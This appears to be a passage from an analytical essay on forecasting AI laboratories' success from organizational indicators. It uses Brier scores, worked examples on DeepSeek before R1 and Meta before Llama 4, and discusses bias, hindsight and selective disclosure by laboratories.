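A Brier score measures how good a probability forecast was. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the base rate alone | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
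| 25%, indicators counted once | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 75%, overlapping indicators multiplied | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If the event occurs, the analyst who mistakenly said 75 percent gets by far the best score, even though that analyst would do much worse than the other two over many forecasts. A single famous surprise can therefore mislead. After R1, whoever had made the boldest claims about DeepSeek looked wisest, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

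The gap between the other two is small. Clearly distinguishing the advantage of 25 percent over 10 percent from luck would take about 130 independent forecasts of this kind. There are fewer leading AI laboratories than that, so a proper test would also have to include smaller questions, such as whether a laboratory will release a model by a certain month or reach a certain score.

Counting correct calls would be a worse way to score analysts than the Brier score. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, an analyst believes that one outcome has a 60 percent chance and its alternative 40 percent. If analysts receive as many points as the probability they gave to whatever happens, this one averages 0.52 points by reporting those probabilities honestly and 0.6 by claiming to be certain of the likelier outcome. The Brier score, where lower is better, removes this incentive to exaggerate, because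 the honest forecast averages 0.24 and the falsely certain one 0.40.

### DeepSeek, using evidence from before R1

Suppose an analyst had tried this on 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released R1. The event to forecast might have been DeepSeek releasing a model by the end of June that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in outside tests. The evidence below was available by 19 January, except possibly the count of departures, which comes from the February 2025 revision of the V3 report. The original December 2024 version may have marked fewer people as having left.

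| Indicator | Evidence | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff continuity | ten of V3's 150 researchers and engineers had left | slightly up |
| Reproduction time | about 14 months to approach GPT-4, seven to match GPT-4o, under three from o1's announcement to a preview of R1 | up |
| Disclosed utilization | about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, on chips with weakened connections | slightly up |
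| Access to chips | 10,000 A100s; free use of the cluster, according to Liang | slightly up |
| Release rhythm | V2 in May, the R1 preview in November, V3 in December | up |
| Methods adopted by rivals | rivals had matched V2's prices, which need not mean using its methods | none |
| Turnover of leaders | Liang still in charge | none |
| Political appointments | none known | none |
| Imposed deadlines | none known, and no outside investors to impose them | slightly up |

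The V3 report also says that training had no unrecoverable failures and never had to restart from an earlier saved copy. This suggests that the engineers knew their machines well, though a company is more likely to advertise a smooth run than a rough one.

Six of the nine indicators point upward, but they are not independent. Liang's money and control probably account for the access to chips, the lack of deadlines and some of the staff continuity. Reproduction time and release rhythm describe the same few models. An analyst who allowed for this overlap might reasonably have tripled the odds, as in the worked example, raising the probability from 10 to 25 percent.

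The direct evidence was much stronger. By the company's own account, DeepSeek's preview of R1 had already beaten o1-preview, the weaker early version of o1, on several reasoning tests. The V3 report said V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", so the company clearly had a better reasoning model internally. V3, which was not a reasoning model, had also beaten o1-preview on a math test. If a laboratory about to match o1 was nine times as likely to produce this evidence as one that was not, the probability that DeepSeek was about to match o1 rises from 25 to 75 percent.

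By January 2025, a careful reader hardly needed the organizational indicators. They would have been more useful in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI had announced o1 and before anyone could test a DeepSeek reasoning model. By then DeepSeek had demonstrated with V2 that it could invent methods and write difficult software, and Liang had described how he ran the laboratory. One of the most relevant clues was a February 2024 DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning, which introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek later used to train R1.

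This success only weakly supports the table, which DeepSeek helped inspire. Indicators chosen after R1 will naturally favor the laboratory that made it.

### Meta, using evidence from before Llama 4

Meta is a harder test. Suppose the forecast date is 4 April 2025, the day before Meta released Llama 4, and the event is its next model ranking in the top ten on LMArena within a month. The definition has to specify the downloadable version, because otherwise a forecaster could claim success from the special version that ranked second, when the released one ranked 32nd.

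Meta's staff continuity looked poor. The V3 report's bibliography lists the first ten names on Meta's original LLaMA paper, from February 2023, and the team behind the Llama 2 paper, from that July. Only five of the ten are on the second paper. Some of the others may have moved to different work at Meta, but Timothée Lacroix had left to co-found Mistral, a French competitor. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, only three of the original 14 authors still worked at Meta. That article appeared after Llama 4, too late for the forecaster to use, but career profiles would have shown most of the departures earlier.

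Meta's reproduction time was also a bad sign, because it had released no reasoning model nearly seven months after OpenAI announced o1. Meta's training methods seemed inefficient too, since DeepSeek's V2 had done better than its own Llama 3 70B with a fifth of the training compute.

Other indicators favored Meta. It reported in its July 2024 paper on Llama 3 that training reached 38 to 43 percent of its chips' peak 16-bit throughput, a higher share than V3 reached even with 8-bit arithmetic. Meta also had more than 100,000 H100s, and many other developers built on its models. Little was public about who approved experiments or set deadlines.

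Because of Meta's resources and past releases, the forecaster might have started at 60 percent. Halving the odds for the bad signs would have given 43 percent. When the released model failed to reach the top ten, the Brier score would have improved from 0.36 to 0.18. But a forecaster who gave more weight to utilization and open publication could easily have raised the odds instead. The table did not clearly predict Meta's disappointing result, and Meta is in this comparison only because of that result.

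### Prejudice and hindsight

Any method that relies on analysts' judgments of foreign managers leaves room for cultural prejudice. Groves's contempt for Soviet workers is an extreme case. American analysts' low opinion of Libya before 1999 was closer to the truth than their later worst-case estimate. But according to *Case Study: Libya*, they generally saw the country as an "inept bungler", and a label like that makes it hard to tell how much of a judgment is based on evidence rather than contempt.

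The best protection against bias is to score things that an outsider can count, and to use the same scoring form for domestic laboratories. By the measures above, DeepSeek kept its staff about as well as Anthropic and much better than Meta. An analyst who expected a Chinese company to be rigid and an American one to be nimble would have to explain that result. Scorers could also work from files with the names removed, although anyone who follows the industry would recognize the more famous laboratories.

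A common form can still be biased, because its designers decide what good management looks like and may take Silicon Valley as the model. Flat hierarchies and self-chosen projects could matter less in a laboratory that does well for other reasons. This is another reason to give such traits ratios near one until someone has collected the frequencies.

Hindsight is harder to remove from a test that uses past cases, because much of the evidence about how a laboratory worked appears only after the laboratory becomes famous. One of the few first-hand accounts of early DeepSeek appeared in August 2026, in *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (中国新闻周刊, 2026). It came from a doctoral student the article calls Chi Yu, who joined as an intern in July 2023, when nobody at the company worked on reinforcement learning. Chi led the early work on the company's software for training language models with reinforcement learning.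 Liang approved of the result and assigned more researchers to help.

This would have been a valuable clue in 2023, and it supports Liang's own description of how DeepSeek treated new ideas. But reporters had little reason to interview interns from laboratories that failed, some of whom may have had just as much freedom. Dated forecasts that the forecaster can't edit would prevent analysts from choosing the evidence afterward. They should cover obscure laboratories as well as famous ones, so that the record doesn't again consist mostly of laboratories that succeeded.

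### Staged openness and silence

Laboratories know that outsiders read their papers, and they can publish what makes them look good. A company could understate its computing power to seem clever, leave failed runs out of a report, or describe a relaxed office to attract recruits. DeepSeek was fairly candid in admitting that its V4 trailed the best American models, but it estimated the gap at about three to six months, while CAISI estimated about eight months from its own tests.

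Some evidence is much harder to fake because outsiders can check it. Anyone can test an open-weight model on new questions, rivals who adopt a published method find out whether it works, and outsiders can often trace the careers of a paper's listed authors. Claims about working hours or who may use the cluster are easy to make and deserve little weight unless former employees confirm them.

Even the harder evidence can disappear when laboratories disclose less. Nolan recounts that in 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers and a tougher internal review. DeepSeek still publishes, but its list for V4.1-Flash identifies several people only by initials, such as "Y.W. M.", which makes them harder to follow from paper to paper. If a laboratory stopped publishing altogether, outsiders would have hardly any way to measure staff continuity, utilization or original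 methods.

A laboratory may stop publishing because its work is going badly or because it has found something worth protecting. An analyst who does not know how often each happens should assign the silence a likelihood ratio of about one, and so should not treat it as a sign of failure. The estimate then moves back toward the base rate, and the analyst should be less confident in it. Career profiles, job postings and tests of any product the laboratory sells can supply some of the information that used to come from its papers.
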